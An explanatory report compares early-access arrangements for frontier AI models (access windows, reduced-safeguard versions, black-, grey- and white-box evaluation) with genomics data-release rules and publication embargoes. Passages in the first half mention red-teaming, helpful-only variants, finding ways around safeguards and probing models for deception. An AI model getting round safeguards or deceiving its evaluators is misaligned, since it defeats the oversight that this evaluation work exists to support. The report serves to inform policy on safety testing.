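# Early Access to New Frontier AI Models: Who Gets It and on What Terms

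## What early access to a frontier model is

Early access to a frontier AI model is permission to use or test it before general availability, the point at which any ordinary customer can use it. The term also covers access to versions the public never gets. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as the best models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops the model usually decides who gets early access and on what terms. Recipients include government agencies, safety testers, security teams, business customers and a few researchers.

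Early access became more important in April 2026, when developers began keeping their most powerful models behind vetted-access programmes, as the trade magazine R&D World (2026) reported. Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos system to approved security partners. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and restricted a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over biosecurity concerns. Approved organisations could now use models that nobody else could buy, rather than just getting an advance look at a product.

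### From training to general availability

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant (post-training). Along the way, the developer saves snapshots of the model and may also keep variants, including a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and will try to answer anything. A system card is the long safety report that accompanies a major model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes both the snapshots and the variants, and gives an unusually full account of what came next.

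Some outsiders use the model even at this stage. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones, but they follow the developer's instructions, so this is closer to employment than to early access. A developer could also let safety testers try snapshots of the model during training. However, the model is still changing, so a finding about a March snapshot may not hold for the model released in May.

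Company staff get access next. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Internal use began on February 24, 2026.

Independent organisations normally first get access to a model during outside testing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for cyber risks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such testing can change a launch only if the results arrive before the developer makes its decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that outside evaluators'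 input contributes to the company's launch decisions.

A limited preview may follow internal use. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic released it to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model is dated April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic notes in a footnote that its safety policy did not require the restriction, so the decision was the company's own judgement and not dictated by any published rule.

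Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available, rather than Mythos Preview itself. Fable 5 was one of two configurations of what Anthropic described as a new model. The other, Claude Mythos 5, had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Some customers had early access to Fable 5 and ran their own tests before its launch, and Anthropic used their feedback in the announcement.

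In November 2026, Anthropic again offered one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users, while Mythos is open to organisations that apply and pass verification for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. "Early" is slightly misleading here, because verified organisations get a version that the public is not going to receive.

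### Who asks to be let in

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) uses the term "access groups" for sets of people with distinct needs, permissions, goals or capabilities. Five such groups outside the developer matter most before a release.

- Government testers want to learn whether a model threatens national security while there is still time to prepare.
- External evaluators, organisations independent of the developer such as the research group METR, want to measure dangerous capabilities and behaviour before the launch decision.
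- Critical-infrastructure defenders, who secure things like power grids, banks, hospitals and the software they run on, want to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.
- Commercial partners want to try the model on their own work and build products on it ahead of competitors.
- Independent researchers, many of them at universities and non-profit institutes, want to study how the model works and fails, and to publish what they find.

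These aims conflict, because a head start helps defenders most when few others have the model, while research is most useful when everyone can read it. An organisation can also belong to more than one group. Google, which builds its own frontier models, was one of roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for cyber defence.

### The terms of a grant

Any grant of access sets when the access starts and ends, how deep it goes, and what the holder may do and publish. A developer can be generous on one of these terms and restrictive on the others, so readers learn very little from being told only that an organisation "had early access".

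The time term sets the access window, the period when one group may use a model before later groups get access. Windows for safety testing are often short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

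Depth of access covers both the model and information about it. Two evaluators may send the same questions to the same system, but one may also know what dual-use material was in the training data, which filters are running and what the developer's own tests found. Charnock and colleagues grade such disclosure from minimal to comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure can be a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Comprehensive disclosure includes full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

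A developer can restrict even a powerful model to narrow uses, as with the defence-only condition on Mythos Preview. Permission to publish is separate from permission to use the model, so an evaluator may be free to run any test it likes and still need the developer's consent to describe the results. Charnock and colleagues build their scheme from model access, information and time, and treat non-disclosure agreements as one of several safeguards against leaks. That is reasonable for a paper about making tests more rigorous. An analysis of who benefits from a head start should consider publication separately, because it determines whether anyone outside the arrangement learns the results.

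The terms also affect one another. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build special test software or re-run failed tests. Permission to retrain parts of a model is therefore much less useful than it sounds if access lasts only a week.

A developer normally grants access on several sets of terms at once. Kembery and Reed (2024) call the whole collection an access regime in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. Their example is a company that gives model weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through an interface, and offers the public a chat window. They also complain that companies' access decisions were often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". OpenAI's safety framework at that time, for instance, mentioned restricting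 dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

### Weights, safeguards and the three kinds of technical access

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell hosted access. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar work call models offered this way closed-weight models.

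Hosting the model makes an access window possible because the developer can see who is using it, limit how much they use it, and end their access on an agreed date. Kembery and colleagues point out that the developer cannot retract the weights once people have downloaded them.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses such requests. Others are separate from it, such as classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a separate safeguard that passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

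That is why vetted users ask for a reduced-safeguard version, one with fewer refusals or filters. Testers, by contrast, want one because when a model declines to write an exploit, they cannot tell whether it is able to write one. Reduced-safeguard versions differ in how much they still refuse. Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but in the company's tests it still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic separately tested the helpful-only variant, which goes further.

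Depth of technical access has its own vocabulary, borrowed from software testing. The table follows the classification by Charnock and colleagues.

| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Misuse, if the version has no safeguards |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word; fine-tune the model on chosen data | Discovery of design secrets and of ways around the safeguards |
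| White-box | See and change the model's internal states, fine-tune it with a custom training objective, and inspect the safety classifiers directly | Reconstruction or theft of the model |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current outside evaluations are black-box. This method can reveal a good deal, but it depends on the tester asking the right question. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, a black-box tester may never see it. A grey-box tester who can read the model's output probabilities may be able to estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. White-box access also lets the tester search the model's internal workings for signs of problems such as deception. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on a model's internals uncover dangerous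 capabilities that testing only inputs and outputs misses.

The depth of access is separate from the model's safeguards, so an evaluator with a helpful-only model and no view of its internals still has black-box access. White-box access does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. The developer can run the evaluator's tools on its own servers or invite the evaluator on site, which lowers the risk of theft but takes staff time that the developer may not want to spare just before a launch.

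### Why a few weeks matter

The value of a month's head start depends on how long a model stays new, and that period has shrunk. R&D World reported in June 2026 that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days so far that year, down from about 170 days in 2023.

The magazine attributes the figures to "one tracker" without naming it. The most likely source is ARK Invest, an investment manager whose figures match, but that is an inference. The magazine also doesn't say which labs the tracker counted or what qualified as a frontier release, and a broad definition would shorten the gap. The number is best treated as approximate.

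A better-documented measure gives a similar result. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability and records how long each leading model stays on top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. None of the 17 models that have led since then, through June 2026, reached 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. Epoch AI measures the time until any company releases a better model, while the tracker measures the time until the same company's next release, so their agreement at roughly 49 days is partly luck. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index, however small, as a change of leader. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would be moderately longer.

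Ordinary access windows are long relative to a 49-day cycle. The 20 business days in the European code are four weeks, or 57% of the cycle. Executive Order 14409, issued in the US in June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That could take up 61% of the cycle, whereas 30 days would have been 18% in 2023. The nine weeks between the Mythos Preview risk report and the launch of Fable 5 were longer than a whole cycle.

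For a defender or a commercial partner, early access may cover most of the time in which a model is the best one available. An independent researcher who has to wait for general availability, and then needs three months for a study, will probably publish on a model that its developer has already replaced. But if a developer delays the launch for outside testing, each added week shortens the already brief period in which its model is the best available. Rapid releases therefore make developers less willing to extend early access, even though they also make it more valuable.

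Genomics is a useful comparison because its projects have had to decide who sees valuable data first and who may publish on it. Since 1996 they have written release agreements that cover priority, publication embargoes and members' privileges. These projects have had to weigh the claims of the people who produced the data against those of everyone waiting to use it. The comparison has limits, because DNA sequences don't pose the hacking risk that a frontier model can.

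## How genomics projects set release dates and publication embargoes

Since the early 1990s, genomics funders and scientists have handled the conflict between producers and users of data mostly by setting dates. Producers must release their data by a set date, and everyone else may have to wait until a later date to publish on it.

### Contreras's two delays

The legal scholar Jorge Contreras devised a method he calls latency analysis for comparing these rules. Contreras (2010), in *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons*, treats a body of scientific data as a commons, a resource that a whole community draws on, and describes it with two variables. Knowledge latency is the delay before data enter the commons, which is set by a retention period. Rights latency is the further delay before people may freely use data they can already see, which is set by a publication embargo.

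The analysis has three steps. The first is to identify the groups with a stake in the commons. For genomic data these include the scientists who generate the data, the scientists who use it, the agencies that pay for it and the people whose DNA it describes.

The second step is to work out what each group wants. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) lists five main aims behind the rules for genome data: coordinating the project, advancing science, minimizing patents and similar claims, protecting human subjects' data, and preserving the data producers' chance to publish first. Some of these aims conflict. Science probably advances fastest if everyone gets the data immediately, but then someone else may publish before the producers do.

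The third step is to mediate between the groups by lengthening or shortening the two delays. Contreras concludes that this makes agreements easier to negotiate. That seems plausible, since people who disagree about who deserves the data can still agree on a number of months. However, adjusting delays can't serve every aim. A DNA donor's privacy matters as much after twelve months as before, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) protects it with a committee that vets requests for sensitive data.

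During a retention period, only the producer can analyse the data. An embargo of the same length lets everyone analyse the data and build on it, and delays only publication.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a data set on January 1, and a rival would need four months to analyse it and write a paper. With a six-month retention period, the rival first sees the data on July 1 and submits a paper on November 1. With immediate release and a six-month embargo, the rival has a paper ready in May and submits it on July 1. To protect the laboratory equally well, the embargo would have to last ten months, which is the six-month retention period plus the four months the rival needs. In exchange for the longer embargo, other scientists can start work on the data six months earlier.

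Retention periods and embargoes also differ in their effect on patents. Washington University in St. Louis' *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields* (2010) explains, in a summary of Contreras's research, that nobody can patent information the public already knows. A producer who hopes for a patent therefore needs a retention period, because data under an embargo are already public.

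Contreras supported embargoes. Quoted in Scientific American's *When should a scientist's data be liberated for all to see?*, he warned that a data commons that favoured users too heavily would not attract enough data. He proposed releasing data publicly but giving the producers some lead time before others could publish.

### From six months to one day

Scientists traditionally shared their data when they published their analysis or soon after, which was sometimes years after they had collected it (Contreras, 2010, *Prepublication Data Release, Latency, and Genome Commons*). In the early 1980s, the Protein Data Bank, a US archive of protein structures, let scientists deposit data and keep outsiders from seeing it for one to four years after the paper came out (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012, *Open science and community norms*). Government-funded human genome researchers had to release data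 within 12 to 18 months of generating it.

In 1992, NIH and the US Department of Energy cut the time limit for sharing data to six months. The two agencies led the American part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how the rule covered all the maps and early sequences the agencies funded, whether or not these were ready for a journal. The agencies called six months a reasonable maximum and encouraged scientists to share sooner. They set no embargo, so anyone could publish on the data as soon as it was released.

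The project's leaders went much further in February 1996, at a meeting in Bermuda sponsored by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. They agreed that large publicly funded centres should put all human sequence in the public domain, releasing partial sequences as soon as possible and submitting finished, annotated ones immediately. The text of these Bermuda Principles reprinted in *Genomic data sharing* (2025) mentions automatic daily release only "in some centres", for stretches of more than 1,000 DNA letters, which is softer than the 24-hour rule people usually remember.

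The participants said they wanted to prevent the sequencing centres from "establishing a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information", which meant restraining themselves and their colleagues. A centre that kept its data to itself for six months could look for the most valuable genes and apply for patents before anyone else had seen the sequence.

Contreras's *Leviathan in the Commons* attributes three goals to NIH: coordinating the many independent centres, speeding up science and limiting patents. Coordination was the oldest goal. Biologists working on the nematode *C. elegans* had shared unpublished data since the 1970s and 1980s to check its quality and track progress. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed sharing human genome data daily. Journals were too slow for centres that needed to know what the others had already sequenced.

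Daily release was adopted because of funders' influence as well as good arguments. Maxson Jones and colleagues give much of the credit to NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. Formal policies were in place by early 1998.

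The Bermuda Principles cut the delay before data became public to about a day, and outsiders could use the data freely as soon as it was released. That was hard on the producers, because competitors could read a centre's data the next day and publish first. Between 1998 and 2003 the Human Genome Project revised its rules several times to explain how outsiders could use the data and still be fair to the people who had generated it.

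### Fort Lauderdale divides the duties

In January 2003, the Wellcome Trust held a meeting on data release in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, with about 40 people, including data producers, users, database managers and journal editors. They reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and extended them to raw sequence data. They also recommended rapid release for any "community resource project", meaning one designed mainly to create data or materials for the whole scientific community. This recommendation did not cover laboratories testing their own hypotheses, which could choose whether to share data early.

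Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), the report of the meeting, divides responsibility among three groups.

- Funders should decide which projects are community resources, make free release a condition of the money, and pay for the producers to do their own first analyses.
- Producers should release good data immediately and without restriction. Where feasible, they should also publish a Project Description at the start, setting out what they plan to produce and analyse, which users can then cite.
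- Users should cite the source, respect the producers' interest in publishing the first major papers, and talk to the producers where plans might overlap.

The participants admitted that this arrangement could not guarantee that producers would publish first. Any restriction strong enough to do so would defeat the purpose of rapid release. They relied on etiquette instead, and asked producers to accept occasional bad manners as "a necessary risk". They also worried that excellent scientists would stop joining such projects if other people kept publishing the results.

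Later accounts often overstate the rights the agreement gave data producers. NHGRI's *Prepublication Data Sharing* (2009), a summary by NIH's genome institute, describes the Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale guidelines as reserving sequencing centres' right to describe and analyse their complete data first. The 2003 Fort Lauderdale report grants no such right. It calls the producers' interest "legitimate" but rules out restrictions on use. Joly and colleagues' table of the main international statements records no position on embargoes for either agreement. Still, within two years of the 2003 report, a project cited its passage about legitimate interests in support of an embargo.

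### Embargoes with an end date

By then, many projects had moved from reading genomes to genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease to find variants that are more common among the patients. A competitor with such a data set can run the main analysis and publish its result first, so data producers had good reason to worry.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British genomics project, introduced the first embargo in 2005. Citing the Fort Lauderdale agreement, it asked users not to publish analyses of its data before its own first paper. It gave no end date for the embargo.

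In 2006, the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN) set a nine-month embargo on publications and presentations. Joly and colleagues identify this as the first time limit on an embargo in genomics. Earlier deadlines had governed when producers had to release their data. GAIN, a partnership of NIH bodies, the Broad Institute research centre, and companies such as Pfizer and Abbott, studied six common diseases.

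NIH adopted a longer embargo in 2007 for all the association studies it funded. Producers deposited their data in dbGaP, NIH's database linking genetic data to health information. Approved users could work on the data immediately, but NIH expected them not to submit papers or present results for up to twelve months after the data became available. Contreras described this arrangement as a compromise. It kept rapid release but added a rights latency, a period of restricted use after release, which the Bermuda Principles did not have.

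ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, defined its embargo more carefully. Its 2008 policy set the length at nine months, distinguished verified from unverified data, and gave examples of how different kinds of study could use each.

In May 2009, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and editors met in Toronto to update the older agreements. Their Toronto Statement, published in *Nature* that September, extended rapid release to other large reference data sets in biology, such as chemical structures and clinical collections, but exempted hypothesis-driven projects. It also openly accepted embargoes, allowing producers a "protected time period" that would ideally end within a year. During this period, users could analyse the data but should leave the first analysis of the whole set to the producers.

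This selection from Joly and colleagues' survey shows that projects combined the two delays in quite different ways. "Short" means producers release data quickly, generally after quality checks.

| Project and year of policy | Retention period | Publication embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, 2005 | Six months after quality control, or until publication if sooner | Until the consortium's first publication, with no end date |
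| GAIN, 2006 | Short | Nine months |
| dbGaP, 2007 | Short | Up to twelve months |
| International Serious Adverse Event Consortium, 2007 | Up to twelve months | Up to nine months |
| ENCODE, 2008 | Short | Nine months |
| MalariaGEN, 2008 | Nine months | A set period announced on the project's website |
| 1000 Genomes Project, 2010 | Short | Until the producers' first paper on the whole data set, with no end date |

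The Serious Adverse Event Consortium, which drug companies largely fund, could keep outsiders from publishing for up to 21 months by combining a retention period before data release with a publication embargo afterward. MalariaGEN had a retention period because much of its data came from researchers in developing countries, who feared that better-equipped laboratories in rich countries would publish first. Joly and colleagues generally oppose retention periods in publicly funded genomics, but regard this as one of the few cases that could justify one.

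### The cancer consortium's rule, worked through

A single end date works well if a project releases all its data at once. But in the International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC), each member project studied a type of tumour and released genomes over months or years, so it was unclear when an embargo should start.

The consortium's 2010 policy applied the embargo to "global analyses", broad studies of a whole data set, and ended it at whichever of three events came first:

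- a member project published its own analysis of the data;
- twelve months passed after the consortium had released a specified quantity of data;
- two years passed after the first release.

The quantity was likely to be 100 tumour samples for common cancers and fewer for rare ones, according to ICGC's publication guidelines. Under the guidelines, the two years also run from the release of the first genome. The following invented dates show the effect for a common cancer whose first genome was released on March 1, 2011.

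| Hundredth genome released | Member project publishes | Embargo ends | Deciding event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2011 | Not before the embargo ends | September 1, 2012 | Twelve months after the hundredth genome |
| June 1, 2012 | Not before the embargo ends | March 1, 2013 | Two years after the first genome |
| September 1, 2011 | February 1, 2012 | February 1, 2012 | Publication |

In the second case, the twelve-month period would have lasted until June 1, 2013, but the two-year limit ended the embargo three months earlier. This happens whenever a project takes more than a year to go from its first genome to its hundredth, so slow producers get less time to analyse a complete data set. A genome released on January 1, 2013 would have had only two months of embargo left.

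The two-year limit is the most valuable part of the rule for users, because they can work out when they will certainly be free to publish from the date of the first release alone. To find out whether the embargo has ended early, they need to know how many genomes the project has released, the threshold for that tumour, and whether a member has published. UK10K, a British sequencing project, adopted much the same limits.

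### How common embargoes were

Joly and colleagues looked for the written policies of genomics projects around the world. They found 77 projects and kept 53, dropping those without an official website, policies in English or publication rules for outside users. Of the 53, 75% had a policy or guideline on releasing data, and 87% had rules on publications and acknowledgements. Only 25% had an embargo, and 28% required users to submit draft papers for review before publication.

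Embargoes were always a minority practice, but an influential one, since the projects that used them were mostly large and international. Joly and colleagues suggest that smaller projects may have kept their data private and shared it informally. Of the twelve embargoes they list individually, three had a limit of nine months, four had a limit of up to twelve months, two followed the cancer consortium's layered rule, and three had no fixed length in the policy.

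The survey missed projects without English-language policies, and it counted only written rules, which are weak evidence of whether users complied. The researchers were the cancer consortium's own subgroup on embargoes, so their doubts about whether embargoes would last carry more weight.

### Why funders turned away from embargoes

Joly and colleagues mainly doubted whether embargoes would work in practice. A project that adds data every few weeks must decide whether the embargo restarts each time, who tells users how much data it has released so far, and what happens if the embargo ends before the producers have finished their paper. It must do this for every data set and pay someone to keep the answers up to date. Joly and colleagues also asked what would follow if a user broke an embargo, a problem that several projects later faced.

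NIH had already drafted a replacement by early 2011. Under the draft, producers would still have submitted their data quickly, and other researchers could have seen what the database contained, but NIH would have withheld the data themselves for six months. After this "blackout period", anyone could have used the data and published on them without restriction. Community resource projects such as The Cancer Genome Atlas would have continued to release data immediately.

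NIH postponed the plan for reasons unrelated to its merits. In February 2011, its biotechnology centre announced that budget cuts would reduce services at the archive that stored much of the world's sequence data. The centre reversed the decision in June, but NIH never adopted the plan in that form.

Three years later, NIH (2014) adopted a similar rule in its Genomic Data Sharing Policy. NIH would release human data within six months of the start of submission or when a journal accepted the first paper, whichever came first, with no restrictions on publication afterwards. Producers generally had until their first publication to release data from other species. The policy applied to grant applications due on or after January 25, 2015, and generally excluded small studies, such as those sequencing fewer than 100 people.

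NIH explained that users had found embargo dates hard to track, especially when one data set had several, and could break an embargo by accident. This is a strong argument against embargoes on data released in stages, but a much weaker one when a data set is released all at once and marked with the date its embargo ends. GAIN's nine-month rule shows that such an embargo was possible.

In Contreras's terms, NIH replaced a rights latency of up to twelve months with a knowledge latency of up to six. Whether producers lost out depends on how fast their competitors work. A rival who needs six months to write a paper could submit it twelve months after data submission began under either rule. Faster rivals can now submit sooner than before, while slower ones have to wait longer. Scientists who only wanted to analyse the data, for instance to check a finding of their own, lost more clearly because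 they now have to wait up to six months to see it. Joly and colleagues had noted that users seemed to prefer embargoes to retention periods for this reason.

NIH also clarified that, for most processed human data, the six months begin only after producers have cleaned the data and started to submit it, typically about three months after generating it. The deadline therefore falls roughly nine months after generation, compared with six under the 1992 rule, which the Bermuda meeting had rejected as too slow. Acceptance of a first paper can still bring the release forward.

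Some scientists objected to the remaining restrictions on principle. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, published in *Science* in 2019, called for an end to limits on data that are already public. It traced those limits to the 2003 Fort Lauderdale report, whose recommendations led to the general practice of letting producers keep "rights" to first publication after release. The paper's quotation marks around "rights" are fair, because the report called for both free use and deference to producers in the same paragraph. Users who took free use seriously could easily offend producers who relied on that deference.

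If anyone could use public data without restriction, funders could still protect data producers, but only by keeping the data private for longer. A strict version of the 2019 proposal could therefore delay release unless funders also required early deposit.

### The case for letting producers publish first

Producers' main argument is that scientists build careers on papers and get far less credit for depositing data. Contreras argued that immediate release under the Bermuda rules is best for science in the abstract, but deprives the people who do the work of the chance to publish and advance. If they can't expect a reward, they may choose other projects or find reasons to share less.

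Many geneticists thought even twelve months was too short. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey of the International Genetic Epidemiology Society in which 56% of respondents disagreed that the dbGaP embargo was long enough. Only 24% had ever contributed data to dbGaP, so the complaint probably didn't come only from people with data to protect. But only 175 members replied, 27% of those asked, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The researchers recommended longer embargoes and more variety in how projects share data.

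NIH heard the same complaint when it sought comments on its 2014 policy. Many commenters on the timelines wanted 12 or 18 months before release, or until publication if that came first, to give them time to check their data and write it up. Others thought the proposed delays were already too long and cited Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale. NIH kept the six-month delay it had proposed.

The NIH's 2007 policy may also have been unfair to partners who never agreed to its rules. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?*, a criticism of the policy, points out that researchers could plan and start a study on other terms, without NIH money, and then fall under the NIH's sharing rules because one later collaborator had an NIH grant.

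The evidence that producers actually withdraw without an embargo is weaker. Joly and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists aged 20 to 39 were less willing than older ones to share data without restrictions, and more willing if restrictions were in place. This is consistent with the producers' argument, but the survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour. The Human Genome Project is a partial counterexample, since its centres released sequence data daily and still completed the genome. However, they had generous funding and few direct competitors, which most laboratories can't count on.

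Joly and colleagues would prefer to change how scientists earn credit. They discuss ways of tracing each use of a data set back to the people who made it, so that a widely used data set would help their careers much as a widely cited paper does. If that worked, data producers would have less need to make others wait to publish. These schemes were at an early stage in 2012, and the researchers expected them to take time.

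Some newer projects have gone back to retention periods. The European Reference Genome Atlas, which sequences European plants and animals, shares data within the project at once but lets each team delay the public upload until its first publication, for at most two years (*The European Reference Genome Atlas*). The cancer consortium's successor, ICGC ARGO (2023), lets the programme that submits data keep it to itself for up to twelve months after standard analyses are complete. Access then widens in stages that depend on membership.

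## Members' privileges and broken rules in genomics

In some genomics projects, drug companies pay for sequencing that public funders would have taken years to afford, and in return they can use the data before anyone else.

### What members paid and how long they had

UK Biobank, a British research resource, holds health records and samples from half a million volunteers. In 2017, the drug companies GSK and Regeneron paid to sequence the exomes of the first 50,000. An exome is the small part of a genome that contains the instructions for making proteins. UK Biobank gave the two companies nine months of exclusive use, after which the data would go to all approved researchers. It said that other researchers doing comparable analyses got the same period, so this was a general rule for people who add data to the resource.

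Regeneron then recruited more companies to sequence the remaining UK Biobank participants. AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen and Pfizer each committed $10 million, and UK Biobank expected the money to bring the full data forward from 2022 to 2019. Regeneron said the companies would have exclusive access for 6 to 12 months, Lincoln Daily News reported. Bristol-Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined by March 2019, according to Regeneron (2019).

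UK Biobank made a similar bargain for whole genomes. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson shared the cost with two British funders, Wellcome and UKRI. The companies had exclusive access for nine months, according to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*.

FinnGen, which links the DNA of about 500,000 Finns to national health registers, also depends on drug companies, which Business Finland's *Advancing the frontiers of personalized medicine through deep collaboration* describes as the project's primary funders. The International Serious Adverse Event Consortium looks for DNA variants that predict dangerous reactions to drugs. Its funders have included Abbott, Amgen, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and the Wellcome Trust, according to *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*, a paper the consortium supported.

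| Project | What members gave | Exclusive period | When others got the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, first 50,000 exomes | The cost of sequencing | Nine months | March 11, 2019 |
| UK Biobank, remaining exomes | $10 million from each of the five companies that joined first | 6 to 12 months | In stages; September 2021 for the first 300,000 exomes as a set |
| UK Biobank, whole genomes | Part of the cost, with public and charitable funders | Nine months | After the exclusive period |
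| FinnGen | Most of the funding | One year, for results | In stages; individual data only through other Finnish bodies |
| Serious Adverse Event Consortium | Funding | Up to twelve months | After that, with up to nine more months before they could publish |

The stated exclusivity period can be a poor guide to how long outsiders wait. GSK and Regeneron planned to finish sequencing the first 50,000 exomes by the end of 2017, but other researchers got the data more than 14 months after that. Nine months of exclusivity explains most of the gap, and late sequencing or data preparation presumably explains the rest. The full exome project also missed its 2019 target, although outsiders got a large part of the data before the original date of 2022.

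FinnGen's *Public data releases* says that partners have results to themselves for one year, after which FinnGen can release them, but the gap can be longer or shorter than that. Partners received results on laboratory tests in the third quarter of 2024, and the public got them on October 14, 2025, between 12 and 16 months later (FinnGen's *Access results*). For a study of individual cell nuclei, FinnGen's *Hyödynnä tuloksia* gives the fourth quarter of 2025 for partners and August 13, 2026, for the public, a gap of less than 11 months.

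Some of the partners' privileges never expire. FinnGen's *How we collaborate* explains that partners can run their own analyses on individual-level data, while the public gets summary results. Finnish and European privacy law prevents FinnGen from passing individual records to outsiders. Any researcher can apply to the Finnish data authority for the health records and to the country's biobanks for the genetic data, but must then combine the two, so partners keep a practical advantage long after the year is up.

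UK Biobank also limited what members could publish during their exclusive period. AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer used the first 300,000 exomes to build a public website linking rare variants to diseases during theirs, and posted a manuscript about it. UK Biobank's *Availability of exome sequence data* explains that the companies agreed to withdraw the manuscript until all approved researchers had the underlying data in September 2021, though the results stayed on the website. The delay meant that other scientists could check the paper when it came out.

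Scientists at the member companies later called the exclusive period essential to the business case for paying. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and drug companies do fund some research without exclusive access. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Pfizer and Takeda, all members of the exome consortium, have also funded the Structural Genomics Consortium, which studies proteins that might be drug targets. Its scientists must put their open-access results in the public domain and may not patent them. The comparison is imperfect, because a data set covering half a million people costs more and probably offers more to a company that sees it first.

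### Celera sold access without an end date

Celera Genomics, the company that raced the public Human Genome Project, published its version of the human genome in *Science* in February 2001. Scientists normally deposited published sequences in GenBank, a public archive, but Celera kept its data on its own website and set terms for using them.

Academic scientists could search the sequence and download up to one million DNA letters a week for free, provided they did not redistribute them. Anyone who wanted more needed a signed statement from their institution promising not to commercialise or redistribute the data. Companies could buy a subscription, or sign an agreement that ruled out commercial use.

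At the free tier's limit of one million letters a week, downloading Celera's sequence of roughly 2.9 billion letters would have taken more than fifty years. The free tier was enough for studying a particular gene, but not for comparing whole genomes. The ban on redistribution also stopped scientists from merging the sequence into public databases, where other people could have improved it. UK Biobank's partners knew when their privilege would end, whereas Celera kept its privilege until it chose to release the sequence publicly in 2005.

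### The HapMap licence

The International HapMap Project, launched in October 2002, had the opposite worry, that outsiders would take public data and restrict its use. The project was mapping haplotypes, groups of DNA variants that people tend to inherit together. A company could download the unfinished map, add some data of its own, patent the combination and charge other scientists for using it. The project called these "parasitic patents".

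To prevent them, the project made users register and accept a licence on screen before they could enter its genotype database, an arrangement known as a click-wrap licence. KEI (2025), a non-profit group that works on intellectual property, reprints the August 2003 version. Users could copy the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, on these conditions:

- They could not restrict anyone else's access to the data.
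- They could not patent the variants, genotypes or haplotypes themselves. They could patent a particular use only if the patent left others free to use the data for other purposes at no cost.
- They could share the data only with people who had confirmed in writing that they had accepted the same licence.

The last condition, which barred users from sharing the data with anyone who had not agreed to the licence, did the most damage. A licence binds only the people who agree to it, so without this rule one user could have given all the data to someone who had not. But the rule also stopped scientists from printing individual genotypes in a paper, because its readers would not have signed. They could publish their conclusions and send the genotypes to other licensees on request. Open databases, which let anyone copy their contents, could not take the data at all.

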